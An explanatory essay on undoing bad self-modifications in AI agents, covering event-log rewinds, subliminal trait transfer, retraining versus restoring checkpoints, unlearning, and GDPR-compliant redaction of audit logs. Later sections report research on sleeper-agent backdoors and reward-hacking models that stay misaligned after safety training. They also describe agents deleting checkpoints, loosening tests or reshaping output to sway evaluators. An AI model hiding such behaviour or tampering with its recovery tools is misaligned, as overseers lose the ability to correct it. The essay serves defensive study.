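The position of a cut in a log matters when someone continues from it, as in a fork or a rewind. Suppose entry 7 is a request to a model and entry 8 is the reply. If the cut comes before entry 7, continuing is safe as far as this request is concerned. If it comes between the two, the log contains a request with no recorded outcome. The service may or may not have carried it out, so an agent that continues may repeat it or wrongly assume that it's done. If the cut comes after entry 8, the agent can continue as long as the software uses the recorded reply instead of asking again.

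Nakajima applied this reasoning to 5,540 public logs from a set of simulated experiments. A log with $n$ entries can be cut in $n+1$ places, so the logs have 317,296 possible cuts in total.

| Claim about the cut | True | True under conditions | Not supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| The state at this point can be computed | 317,296 | 0 | 0 |
| The agent can continue from here | 160,076 | 120,969 | 36,251 |
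| The world is as if the later entries had never happened | 150,230 | 24,172 | 142,894 |

The state can be computed at every cut, as event sourcing is meant to ensure. But 36,251 cuts, about 11%, come right after a request to a model whose reply is missing from the remaining log, and an agent can't safely continue from there. At another 38%, it can continue only if the software serves recorded replies instead of calling the model again. An agent can continue unconditionally from 160,076 cuts, but all of them come before a run's first model call, when there was nothing outside the system to repeat.

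The last row is deliberately strict. It treats every model call as irreversible because someone had to pay for it, so most of the 142,894 failures mean that a bill already existed. A company that cared only about payments to customers would count far fewer. The test of whether an agent can continue is lenient in one respect, since it assumes the operator is right that the outside world matches the log up to the cut.

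People had forked these runs 121 times, and the forks copied all 16,625 earlier entries correctly. None of the forks started after a model call, so they don't test the difficult cases. Nakajima built one test fork that inherited a recorded model reply, and it used the reply without a new call. Since the logs and the test come from the same family of software, other systems may do better or worse.

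Two further points from the study apply to any system. A service that reports a failure may still have carried out part of the request, so the agent can't assume that nothing happened. And even when a compensation succeeds, other people or programs may have already reacted to the original effect while it was visible.

### The $40 refund

In the support agent's case, neither approach brings back the $40, but they differ in whether the agent still has a record of the refund. This matters if the customer finds the receipt a week later and asks for another $40 for the same kettle.

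If the company has restored a checkpoint from before the rule, the agent runs on prompt v1 and has no record of the earlier conversation. The customer has a valid receipt, so the agent pays another $40. This is a forgotten action of the kind Wu and colleagues describe, and checking the receipt would not catch it. A duplicate check at the bank probably wouldn't either, because the new request has a new reference and a different reason.

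A rewind marker in the event log leads to the same mistake by default. The refund is still recorded as entry 4, but the model no longer reads that entry. In Nakajima's terms, the company can compute the state at entry 1, but the condition for continuing from there doesn't hold, because the outside world no longer matches entry 1. The company has $40 less, and the customer may have an email promising refunds without a receipt.

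If the company has added an offsetting entry that withdraws only the rule, the refund remains part of the current state. An advantage of this compensating change is that the agent can look up the order, find that it has already paid and decline a second refund. Although the agent's state now includes a payment that no current rule allows, it is consistent because it records what happened.

The company can get the same protection with a restore if it keeps its record of payments outside the recovery boundary and has the refund tool check the order number before paying. It can also give the restored agent a list of what it sent out after the checkpoint, including payments and promises. The agent would then have the old prompt and an up-to-date account of its dealings with customers. This is close to Elnozahy and colleagues' requirement that a recovered system's internal state be consistent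 with what outsiders have already seen.

To recover the money, the company would have needed to act before paying. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* recommends identifying an update's irreversible effects before enabling it, and controlling those effects more strictly. For the refund rule, the company could have held each payment for two days before sending it to the bank. A restore could then have cancelled any payments still waiting, much as the time delay on the stolen ether gave Ethereum's developers a chance to respond. But honest customers would have waited two days longer for their money, and if the company took a few weeks to notice that people were abusing the rule, most of the payments would have gone out anyway.

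## Influence that survives in weights, data and copies

The support company can delete the refund rule from its agent's prompt in a minute, but this doesn't change the adapter's weights or the copy, which still has the rule in its own prompt and permission to pay refunds.

The adapter and the copy both descend from the faulty version. So do the transcripts, any summary that mentions the rule, and anything the copy has written or trained since it started.

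### Listing the descendants

The company has to find these things before it can repair them. In their October 2026 survey of self-evolving agents, Chen and colleagues argue that a claim of recovery covers only the descendants that someone has found, repaired and tested. An operator can compile the list from the stores it can read, the records of what came from what, and the traces of what the agent loaded. If $D$ is the set of known descendants that need repair, and $R$ is the part of it that the operator has repaired and tested, the completeness of the recovery is

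$$\frac{|R|}{|D|}.$$

Suppose the company finds 12 descendants and 9 pass their tests after repair, giving a recovery rate of 75%. This rate leaves out descendants nobody knows about, so it can reach 100% while a thirteenth, running on an engineer's laptop, is still paying refunds. Chen and colleagues therefore want operators to state which descendants they could not reach and what remains uncertain. They also advise recording where suspect items came from before deleting any, because deletion can destroy the evidence needed to find the others.

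Proving that a recovery worked is harder than proving that an attack works, because one successful attempt proves the attack, but a recovery has to cover every place where the influence could act again. A month without incidents proves little, since the trigger, such as a customer writing in without a receipt, may not have occurred.

The 683 papers in the survey offer little evidence on repairing the descendants of harmful entries. Most of the work focuses on keeping harmful entries out or blocking them when they take effect. SafeEvolve, for example, retires unsafe skills (reusable procedures that an agent writes for itself), and in tests the agents never retrieved a retired skill again. The tests did not cover anything the agents had already derived from those skills. Tracing can also fail when an agent rewrites a malicious skill in its own words, because the agent is then the author of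 the new version.

Someone can at least search text for the word "receipt". Influence that passes through training data may leave nothing to search for.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

The simplest repair for the adapter seemed to be training a new one on only the transcripts that didn't involve the refund rule. Research on subliminal learning suggests that this may not be enough.

Cloud, Le and colleagues reported the effect in 2025 and published it in Nature in 2026. van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the main experiment, which goes as follows:

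1. The researchers give a model, the teacher, a trait. For example, its system prompt says that it loves owls and thinks about them all the time.
2. The teacher continues lists of random numbers, 30,000 times.
3. A filter discards every reply that isn't a correctly formatted list of numbers, and the researchers keep 10,000 of the rest.
4. They fine-tune a fresh copy of the same base model, the student, on those numbers.
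5. They ask the student for its favourite animal, and compare it with a control student that learned from the numbers of an ordinary model.

The student tends to prefer the teacher's animal, although the teacher's data contained only numbers. Cloud and colleagues found the same effect when the data was computer code or written reasoning, and when the trait was harmful behaviour rather than a favourite animal.

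Van der Weijden and colleagues confirmed the effect for animals and found a stronger one for politicians. When the teacher's trait was admiration for Donald Trump, a student based on the open model Qwen2.5-7B named Trump in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control. They trained a simple classifier to tell a teacher's numbers from ordinary ones, and it did barely better than guessing. A person checking the data would presumably do no better.

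Why a trait would travel this way is easiest to see when teacher and student start from the same weights $\theta_0$. Let the teacher's weights be $\theta_0 + d$, where $d$ is the small change that gave it the trait. On any input, the teacher's output differs from the base model's by about $Jd$, where the matrix $J$ describes how the output responds to small changes in the weights. A student that takes one small training step of size $\eta$ to imitate this output, with squared error as the loss, moves by $s = \eta J^{\top}Jd$. Then

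$$s \cdot d = \eta\,\lVert Jd \rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

So the step never moves the student away from the teacher's change, and usually moves it closer, whatever the input was about. If the student starts from other weights, its $J$ differs and the argument no longer holds. In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, the trait transferred only when the two models shared a base or behaved very similarly.

### How far the limit to related models holds

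Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested this limit in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, using small models whose training histories are public. They counted the runs in which a student preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every control student did, and measured how much the preference rose in those runs.

| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median rise in those runs |
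|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Different architectures | 14% | 2.5 points |

Even in the rows with unrelated models, such runs occur more often than expected by chance, so a shared base isn't necessary, but the effect is far weaker without one. Operators worried about inherited traits can reduce the risk considerably by generating training data with a model from another family.

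Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) are more sceptical in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, which refers to the common kind of adapter. In the models they tested, the effect was strongest at medium adapter sizes and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on context. A Qwen student that had learned from a teacher with a preference for wolves mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers under the system prompt used in training and in 13% under an empty one, against 9% for the base model. "Artifact" may be too strong a word, since Tang and colleagues saw transfer when they trained all the weights of a small model. The dispute hardly matters for the support company, because it trains an adapter and runs its agent under much the same prompt as in training.

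The company's cleaned transcripts are close to the experimental design. A model with an instruction in its prompt wrote them, a filter removed the conversations about the instruction, and a new adapter on the same base would learn from the rest. One difference favours the company, because its rule about receipts is much milder than a prompt about loving owls, and none of these studies tested anything so mild. Some models may also be nearly immune. Van der Weijden and colleagues found almost no effect in Ministral 8B, and nobody yet knows why.

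Testing the new adapter on refunds alone could miss related traits. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a student can pick up a related trait more strongly than the teacher's own trait. The new adapter might be strict about receipts but relaxed about return deadlines.

### Ten generations

A trait can also pass through a student to later models. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained a model to prefer owls, had it write numbers, and trained a fresh copy of the base model on them. They continued for ten generations of fresh copies, each trained on numbers from the one before, and ran three separate chains. The models first trained to prefer owls mentioned them in every answer to questions about animals. The rate fell to 55.6% after one generation and 21.1% after ten. The base model mentioned no owls in 300 answers.

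The researchers then removed the system prompt that the students had trained under, and the tenth-generation students stopped mentioning owls. But measurements of the models' internal activity still showed part of the original shift towards owls on every question. When the researchers added the internal difference between a tenth-generation student and the base model to the base model, it began to mention owls in 19% of answers, even without the system prompt. An operator who had tested the student only by asking it questions without the system prompt would have concluded that the influence was gone.

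The rates may not be typical. The filter kept between 1.5% and 96.5% of the numbers from eight teachers that differed only in their random seed, and the researchers chose two of their three chains because the filter had kept so many. In a fourth chain, the filter rejected nearly everything and the trait died out. The internal measurement also requires the original owl-loving models for comparison, and an operator who doesn't know what to look for won't have them.

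The support company can't end the original agent's influence just by switching it off if someone has trained a model on transcripts the copy wrote. The company's list of the agent's descendants has to include data as well as running systems.

### Retraining as a compensating change

If the company can't or won't go back to earlier weights, it can train the current model further on examples of the behaviour it wants. This is the equivalent of appending a compensating change.

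The best evidence for this approach comes from an OpenAI paper, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), which studied how a model fine-tuned on one narrow bad habit can misbehave much more widely. The researchers trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security holes, and it began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Then they trained it on correct code. After 35 steps of four examples each, 0.1% of its answers were still misaligned, which was a single ambiguous case. Training on the same amount of correct health advice instead left 0.5% misaligned.

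A habit that took thousands of examples to teach mostly went away after little more than a hundred. On a wider set of tests, a few kinds of misbehaviour had not returned to their original level after 180 steps. The model retrained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on correct code, which suggests that retraining works best on the kind of task that caused the problem. Wang and colleagues limit their conclusion to this type of misalignment.

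Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, searched more thoroughly for misalignment that remained after retraining. They also trained GPT-4o on insecure code, and then on up to 10,000 examples of ordinary helpful conversation. The resulting model looked aligned on the usual test questions. When they added an instruction to format the answer as code, misaligned answers were about ten times as frequent, at 0.41%, whereas GPT-4o without the insecure-code training gave none.

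Retraining had clearly removed most of the problem. The results are worse for a model that learns good and bad examples at the same time, as the support agent's adapter did. With 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary conversation, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to under 0.4% of the usual questions and to 22.3% of those with the formatting instruction. An adapter trained mostly on harmless transcripts might similarly behave well until a customer asks for a refund.

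### Behaviour that safety training left in place

Earlier work had shown that safety training can miss a behaviour completely. In the Sleeper Agents study of January 2024, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained models to behave well unless a certain cue, such as a particular year, appeared in the prompt. The hidden behaviour survived the standard kinds of safety training and was most persistent in the largest models. Because the researchers had planted the behaviour on purpose, the study left open whether anything similar would arise by accident.

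In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found a case that came closer. A model learned during training to cheat on programming tasks by passing the automatic checks without solving the problem, and it went on to misbehave in other ways. Safety training with chat-style prompts made it behave well in chats, but it continued to misbehave on agentic tasks. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports an independent replication, in an open test environment, of the step from cheating to wider misalignment.

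### Whether the repair lasts

A self-modifying system keeps learning after a repair, so the repair has to withstand more training. In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested this with GPT-OSS-20B, an open model. They first made the model misaligned by training it on insecure code, then removed the behaviour in several ways and trained the repaired models on insecure code again. The table gives the share of misaligned answers.

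| Method of removal | Before removal | After removal | After 18,000 more insecure examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on good answers | 29.5% | 3.83% | 14.82% |
| Reinforcement learning | 29.5% | 3.15% | 6.28% |
| PEARL, the researchers' own method | 29.5% | 1.02% | under 2% |

PEARL is a form of reinforcement learning that starts the model partway through one of its own earlier bad answers and rewards it for recovering. The model practises getting out of situations it would rarely reach by itself after ordinary retraining.

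Insecure code had taken the original, well-behaved model to 29.5%, so the second round of it may simply have taught the behaviour again. The rebound to 14.82% therefore does not prove that the old behaviour had survived in the weights. Harmless training is the better test, and broad misalignment hardly changed after 6,000 examples of unrelated reasoning. In a separate experiment on a model trained to cheat by following hints in exam questions, unrelated training did raise the rate of cheating, from 5.9% to 11.1% in the version repaired by ordinary retraining and from 2.0% to 4.1% in the version repaired with PEARL. But the untouched model had followed such hints 26.1% of the time, so the unrelated training may only have weakened the repair.

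Under either explanation, the support company's agent can show the generous habit again if it keeps learning from transcripts and some of them still come from the copy.

### Knowledge that comes back

Researchers on unlearning, which means training a model to lose particular knowledge, have studied this problem for longer. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024), models that had unlearned certain texts were trained a little more on part of the same material, with key names left out, and could then produce those names. A review, *SoK* (2025), concludes that a common family of methods suppresses knowledge rather than erasing it, since even harmless, loosely related training can bring it back.

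Prompting alone may not reveal influence that survives in a model's weights. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) reports on a model from which neither clever prompting nor compressing the weights recovered what had been unlearned, but further training did. A model can therefore pass every prompting test and still return to its old state after a short training run.

Newer methods hold up better, though unevenly. The method in *BLADE* (2026) forgets well, but its forgetting and that of its closest rival weakened after a single training pass over the forgotten material. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) reports more durable forgetting. After relearning two of five forgotten topics for 1,000 steps, the model answered only 9 of 60 questions on the other three. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) compares methods at the same level of forgetting and finds that different amounts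 come back, so a score taken right after unlearning doesn't predict how long the forgetting will last.

### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of test. Wang and colleagues used general questions and found almost no misalignment left. Dubiński and colleagues used questions that resembled the bad training data and found that some remained, in the same kind of model and after far more retraining. The Anthropic team found good behaviour in chats but bad behaviour in agentic work. Measurements inside a model can also conflict with tests of its behaviour. Wang and colleagues identified an internal feature, which they call a toxic persona, that became more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, even though the model's answers to the test questions still showed no misalignment.

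Retraining also has to use examples that bring out the behaviour. Training changes a model according to its errors on the examples it sees, and a model that misbehaves only when it sees a hidden cue makes no such errors on examples without the cue. Training on those examples, however long it lasts, creates little pressure to change the hidden behaviour. In the OpenAI experiment, the bad habit showed up everywhere, so almost any good example corrected it. Whether the examples bring out the behaviour probably matters more than how many there are, though He and colleagues' results suggest that the training method matters too.

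The studies also differ in whether a clean checkpoint existed. OpenAI still had the original GPT-4o, so retraining was optional and anyone could compare the retrained model with the original. When people want a model to forget certain facts, it usually learned them in its original training along with everything else, so no earlier version has the general ability without the facts. When a model learns to cheat during a long reinforcement learning run, an earlier checkpoint exists, but it lacks the useful skill the run was meant to teach.

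Saving checkpoints during training can narrow that gap. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned on a narrow task master the task before they become broadly misaligned, so an operator who kept the intermediate versions might find one that has the skill but not the misbehaviour. Broad misalignment was also rarer than the early studies implied, appearing consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion weights.

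### Restoring or retraining

| | Restore earlier weights | Retrain the current weights |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty | The weights match the saved file exactly, so the only doubt is whether the file predates the fault | No greater than the tests, which may miss behaviour that needs a cue |
| Good changes since | Lost | Mostly kept, though the training can do damage |
| Cost | Storage beforehand, then relearning what was lost | Good examples, some computing, and new tests after every later update |

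Restoring a clean checkpoint is the better choice when one exists and little of value has happened since. It is certain to remove the behaviour from the weights, so nobody has to guess which cue might trigger it. However, a restored model can acquire the behaviour again if it then trains on old transcripts.

Retraining makes more sense when rolling back would discard months of useful learning, or when no clean version exists. It can take little computing, as the 35 steps on GPT-4o show, and most of the effort is probably in testing. Retraining can also fail. When He and colleagues applied plain reinforcement learning to a small model that cheated on exam questions, its accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 46.8% to 25.1%, and it still cheated 74.8% of the time.

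The support company kept the base model, so it doesn't need to retrain its adapter and can stop loading it. The safest training data for a new adapter is the transcripts from before the rule. If there are too few, the company could keep customers' opening messages from later weeks and have the clean agent answer them. That loses the rest of each conversation but removes the text the old agent wrote.

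The company has to treat the copy the same way. It can quickly stop the copy and start a new one from the clean version, and it can restore any useful plain text the copy wrote, such as a note about a courier's new opening hours, after someone has read it. It should drop any adapter the copy trained for itself and remove the copy's transcripts from the training data. It should then test both agents with customers who have no receipt, using the agents' everyday prompt and message format.

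## Keeping a complete record when data must be erased

To find everything that came from the refund rule, the support company needs its old logs and transcripts, which are full of customers' names, addresses and complaints. Suppose a customer, Maria Keller, asks the company to delete what it holds about her. An audit trail is most useful if nobody can remove anything from it, and now the company has to remove something. It would face the same problem if someone uploaded illegal images to a shared log. (A leaked password is easier, because the company can change the password and leave the old one on record.)

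### What the law requires

Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), *Right to erasure (‘right to be forgotten’)* (2016), lets people have an organisation erase their personal data without undue delay. The right applies on certain grounds, such as when the organisation no longer needs the data. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *The right to erasure (Articles 17 & 19 of the GDPR)* lists several exceptions, including data that an organisation needs to comply with a legal obligation. If tax law requires the company to record the $40 it paid Keller, it can keep that record while erasing her explanation of why she returned the kettle. The company must also take reasonable steps to pass her request on to other organisations that process the data.

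The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), where the EU's national privacy regulators agree on common guidance, advised in its draft guidelines (2025) against storing personal data on a blockchain, the hardest kind of log to edit, if this conflicts with data protection principles. It adopted the final *Guidelines on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026) on 7 July 2026. Some people had argued during the consultation that a blockchain's immutability takes precedence over the GDPR, which the EDPB (2026) called a misinterpretation. A company that runs an append-only log alone presumably has even less of an excuse, since it can edit the log. The EDPB also clarified that event logs and transaction identifiers can be personal data if they help to identify someone.

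As adopted in 2024, the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to log events automatically, including events that help to identify risks and substantial modifications (Article 12). The companies that provide and use these systems must keep the logs for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise (Articles 19 and 26).

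These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Most systems already in service by the relevant date come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. It is unclear whether changes that a system makes to itself would count. The regulation also lets the EU's AI Office order companies it supervises to keep any data the office needs to check compliance, and such an order would probably fall under the GDPR's exception for legal obligations.

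The support agent probably isn't high-risk. Even for high-risk systems, the legal conflict seems fairly narrow, since a record of events rarely has to include a customer's exact words. Erasure is harder to reconcile with replay, which needs the exact text the model read.

### Keeping the data, or its key, outside the log

The simplest method is to keep personal data out of the log. The log entry contains a random reference, such as "note 8841", and the text of the note is stored in an ordinary database. If the company has to erase the note, it deletes the text from the database, and the log entry remains as a record that the agent wrote a note at a certain time.

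However, nobody can then replay any model call that included the note. ActiveGraph, for example, couldn't rebuild the request, so it couldn't find the matching stored reply. Stored replies may also quote the customer, so the company may have to delete some of those too.

Another method is to encrypt each customer's data in the log with a separate key and destroy that key on request. This is useful when many machines hold the log, because every copy becomes unreadable at once, including old backups and copies on machines that are switched off. It limits replay as much as deleting the text does.

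Destroying a key is less final than deleting the text. National Law Review notes that the EDPB's draft treats encrypted data as still personal, and anyone who kept a copy could read it if the encryption were broken. Every copy of the key must also be destroyed. If the key store lies inside the recovery boundary, restoring last week's checkpoint brings back Keller's key and makes her data readable again. The company should therefore keep a list of destroyed keys outside the boundary and delete those keys again after every restore. Anything the agent wrote from the decrypted text, such as a summary, also remains readable.

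### A five-entry chain with one entry redacted

A company can also delete the text of an entry and leave a marker in its place. To show that it hasn't changed anything else, it can use a hash chain. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint, and in practice nobody can find a different text with the same one. In a hash chain, each link combines the previous link with the fingerprint of the new entry:

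$$h_i = H(h_{i-1}, c_i),$$

where $c_i$ is the fingerprint of entry $i$ and $h_i$ is its link. To make the example easy to check, let $H$ multiply the previous link by 7, add the fingerprint and keep the last two digits, starting from $h_0 = 0$. (A real hash function is far more complicated, so that nobody can work backwards from the links.)

| Entry | Content | Fingerprint | Link |
|---|---|---|---|
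| 1 | The agent starts with prompt v1 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | The agent repairs its order-lookup tool | 45 | 29 |
| 3 | The agent notes that Maria Keller returned a kettle late because she was in hospital | 30 | 33 |
| 4 | The agent adds a rule to accept late returns from customers who were ill | 08 | 39 |
| 5 | The company raises the refund limit to $60 | 61 | 34 |

Suppose an outside auditor wrote down the last link, 34, before Keller made her request. The company deletes the text of entry 3, keeps its fingerprint and adds an entry 6 that records who redacted it and when. The auditor can still recompute the first five links. The third is still 33, from $7 \times 29 + 30 = 233$, and the fifth is still 34. So the auditor knows that the other four entries are unchanged and that there was an entry between entries 2 and 4. If the company had also altered entry 4, so that its fingerprint became 09,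 the fifth link would be 41.

If the company deleted the fingerprint and kept only the link, 33, the auditor could still check entries 4 and 5 against the final link. But nobody could check that 33 follows from 29, so the company could alter the entries before the gap, 1 and 2, without changing the final link.

Several things are lost even if the fingerprint stays:

- Nobody can recompute the agent's memory as it was after entry 3.
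- Nobody can replay the model call that produced entry 4, so the log no longer shows why the agent added the rule.
- If the deleted text contained a witness, such as the old value of a setting, the company can no longer use it to undo the change.

A plain fingerprint can also reveal the text. Someone who suspects that entry 3 was about Keller could write out likely sentences, compute their fingerprints and look for a match. The company can prevent this by mixing a long random number into each text before computing its fingerprint, and destroying that number along with the text. Nobody can then test guesses, but someone with a genuine copy of the note can no longer prove that it is genuine.

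The rule in entry 4 can stay because it doesn't identify Keller, even though her case led to it. If the agent had written her name into the rule, the company would have to change the current prompt as well.

### Rewriting a block without breaking the chain

Ateniese, Magri and colleagues (2017), in *Redactable Blockchain*, proposed a way to change an old block without breaking the links after it. They wanted to make it possible to remove inappropriate content and to honour the right to be forgotten. Their method uses a chameleon hash, which works like an ordinary hash function for everyone except the holder of a secret key. The simplest kind computes the hash of a message $m$ and a random number $r$ as

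$$g^m y^r \bmod p, \qquad y = g^x,$$

where $g$, $y$ and $p$ are public and $x$ is the secret key. For example, let $p = 23$, $g = 4$ and $x = 3$, so $y = 18$. The message 5 with the random number 4 has the hash 2. To replace the message with 2, the key holder needs a new random number $r'$ for which $2 + 3r'$ and $5 + 3 \times 4$ leave the same remainder when divided by 11. (The powers of 4 repeat every 11 steps.) The answer is $r' = 5$, and the hash is still 2.

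With this simplest kind, anyone who saved both versions can calculate the secret key, since $(5-2)/(5-4) = 3$, and then rewrite other blocks. Redactable blockchains therefore need a stronger variant. *Redactable Blockchains* (2025) compares the security of the different variants.

It is difficult to decide who should hold the key. Ateniese and colleagues designed their method mainly for blockchains with a known set of members, who can each hold a share of the key and compute the replacement together. *Redactable Blockchain in the Permissionless Setting* (2019) points out that this doesn't scale to Bitcoin's thousands of users. If one trusted party holds the key instead, *GDPR-Compliant Use of Blockchain for Secure Usage Logs* (2021) questions why anyone would still use a blockchain. It adds that any node can copy the old entry before accepting the new one, so the method can't guarantee privacy.

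For an audit trail, a chameleon hash is worse than a visible marker. A company could rewrite the refund rule's entry to show a limit of $5 instead of $50, and every link would still match. A replay would run without an error and produce a state that never existed, unless the software also kept a separate record of edits. A company that runs its own log can use a marker instead of a chameleon hash.

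### Redaction in Anthropic's agent memory

At least one current product combines unchangeable history with redaction. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* describes stores of text notes that agents on its Managed Agents service can read and write across sessions. Each change to a note adds a version that records the time and the user, API key or session responsible. To roll back, an operator copies the text of an old version into a new one, so the history stays intact.

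Redaction removes a version's content but keeps the record of who changed the note and when. The support company would erase a note about Keller in two steps:

1. It deletes the note or replaces its text, because the service refuses to redact the current version of a live note.
2. It redacts every earlier version that mentions Keller.

Deleting the note leaves its earlier versions in place. The service keeps versions for 30 days, but it keeps the most recent ones however old they are, so the company can't rely on expiry to erase them.

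According to Anthropic's *Memory Versions*, a redacted version has no text, file path, size or hash. Removing the path makes sense because it might contain a customer's name, and removing the hash prevents the guessing attack. But an auditor then can't check the history the way the five-entry chain allows, and has to trust Anthropic's record.

The same text may also exist elsewhere. The agent's reads and writes appear in the session's event stream, and the company may have exported old versions to keep them longer than 30 days. Anthropic also offers "dreaming" sessions, which condense a store's notes into a new store and leave the original unchanged. The company would have to search all of these for Keller's details.

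### Why weights can't prove an erasure

If the agent trained an adapter on Keller's conversation, the company may want to show that the adapter no longer depends on it. In *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue that nobody can prove this from the weights, because training on different data can produce the same weights.

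This is because each training step uses the average over a batch of examples. In the earlier model with a single weight, each step moves the weight halfway to the batch's average target. If the weight starts at 0, a batch with targets 4 and 0 has an average of 2 and moves the weight to 1. A batch with targets 3 and 1 does the same. If the example with target 4 came from Keller, the company could claim that it had used the other batch, and the weight would be 1 in either case.

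The company might offer a training log as proof. An auditor would start from each saved state $w_i$, repeat the step with the logged batch $x_i$, and accept the log if every result is close enough to the next saved state:

$$d\big(w_{i+1},\, g(w_i, x_i)\big) \le \varepsilon,$$

where $g$ is the training step, $d$ measures the distance between two sets of weights, and $\varepsilon$ allows for rounding differences between machines. But the company has the original log, so it can keep all the saved states and replace only the batches that contained Keller's data. Thudi and colleagues call this forging.

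They tried it on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. For each step that had used the unwanted example, they drew many random batches without it and picked the one whose result came closest to the logged state. With batches of 1,000 images the error was about one millionth, and it grew as batches got smaller. Even when they drew only from a fixed set of 1,000 images, a sixtieth of the data, the error stayed below one ten-thousandth.

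Forbidding changes to the log wouldn't solve the problem, they add, because the company could write a new one. They conclude that a company can credibly claim only that it followed a particular erasure procedure, and only if an outsider can check that it did. So the company needs a record of the training process that it doesn't control alone.

Tests on the finished model can still prove that the erasure failed, for example by showing that the adapter repeats Keller's address. But passing every test doesn't prove that the company removed her data.

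### Replies and later methods

*Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) questions how easy forging is in practice. It makes success depend on the auditor's tolerance $\varepsilon$, and finds that existing attacks don't match the original steps closely enough to fool a strict auditor. Even an error of one millionth can be much larger than the rounding differences between machines.

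*The Measure of Deception* (2025) studies the set of data points that would reproduce a given training step within a tolerance $\varepsilon$. It proves that the size of this set is bounded by

$$\varepsilon^{(d-r)/2},$$

where $d$ is the number of dimensions in the data and $r$ is a smaller number that depends on the model and the data. If $d - r$ were 20, a tolerance of 0.01 would give a bound of $10^{-20}$. Finding such a point by random sampling is therefore extremely unlikely. The paper makes an exception for data that someone has engineered for the purpose, which limits the comfort here, since a dishonest company would be free to do that.

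These results weaken the attack but not the main argument, since the auditor still relies on a log and not on the final weights. Other researchers have tried to make the process itself checkable. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025) surveys two approaches. One runs the training in a protected part of a processor that the company can't tamper with. The other combines hash chains with short cryptographic proofs that the company performed the computation correctly, so an auditor doesn't have to repeat the training. *zkUnlearner* (2025) presents proofs designed to resist two known ways of forging, including the random sampling that Thudi and colleagues used.

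*Towards Verifiable Federated Unlearning* (2025) proposes recording each unlearning action on a shared ledger, with hashes, when several organisations train a model together. After a rollback, an auditor could check whether the restored model is consistent with the recorded erasures. This would address the risk of an operator restoring an old model that still contains a person's deleted data.

All of this requires planning. *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (2026) notes that such checks need a compatible training method and a provider that keeps and discloses the necessary records. The paper instead looks for evidence in a finished model's internal computation. This could help with models whose training nobody recorded, but it can't rule out that a different dataset would have produced the same weights.

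Verification can also conflict with privacy. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) tested eleven methods for making language models forget data. No method achieved all four goals: forgetting the data, keeping the model useful, hiding whose data had been in the training set, and giving the affected person verifiable evidence. The paper compares the unlearned model with the original and treats a clear difference on someone's data as evidence of deletion. The same difference can reveal to an outsider that the person's data was in the training set. The paper reduces this risk by showing the difference only to auditors and suppressing it in the model's ordinary answers. But the comparison still needs the original model, which learned from the data.

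For the support company, retraining is probably easier to defend than any of these methods. The company can delete Keller's transcripts, train a new adapter from the untouched base model, and let an auditor rerun the training on the remaining transcripts. An auditor who recorded the transcripts' fingerprints before Keller's request could also check that the company hadn't added engineered transcripts. The log would need to identify the base model, the training code and the random seed, and list the transcripts by random reference. The company would also have to delete the old adapter and any checkpoint that contains it, so it could no longer restore that adapter.

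## Who controls recovery and when it is triggered

The auditor could trust the check of the support company's log only because the company couldn't change a number the auditor had already written down. The company needs similar protection from its own agent. An agent that can edit files, code and settings may also be able to edit the log, checkpoints, tests and undo commands the company would use to reverse the agent's changes.

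### Keeping the recovery tools out of reach

An agent can accidentally disable its own recovery. Suppose the support agent runs short of disk space and deletes the largest files it hasn't opened lately, which are its old checkpoints. It might also shorten the log to speed up replay, loosen a test that keeps failing, or break the restore command while tidying the harness. Each change could look like sensible maintenance, and nobody would notice the damage until they needed to undo something.

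The remedy is to keep all four things outside the agent's permissions, for example on another machine under an account the agent can't use. The agent can still read its history and propose changes. L3M protects its log this way by letting only the harness write to it. The success-story algorithm was less strict, because the learning program could delay its own evaluation.

An agent can also influence a test without changing the test itself. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* gives the example of an agent changing the format of the output that the evaluator reads. The paper's remedy is to freeze each proposed change before drawing its test cases. If the agent then revises the change based on the results, the revised version needs new test cases.

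### Why an agent might resist

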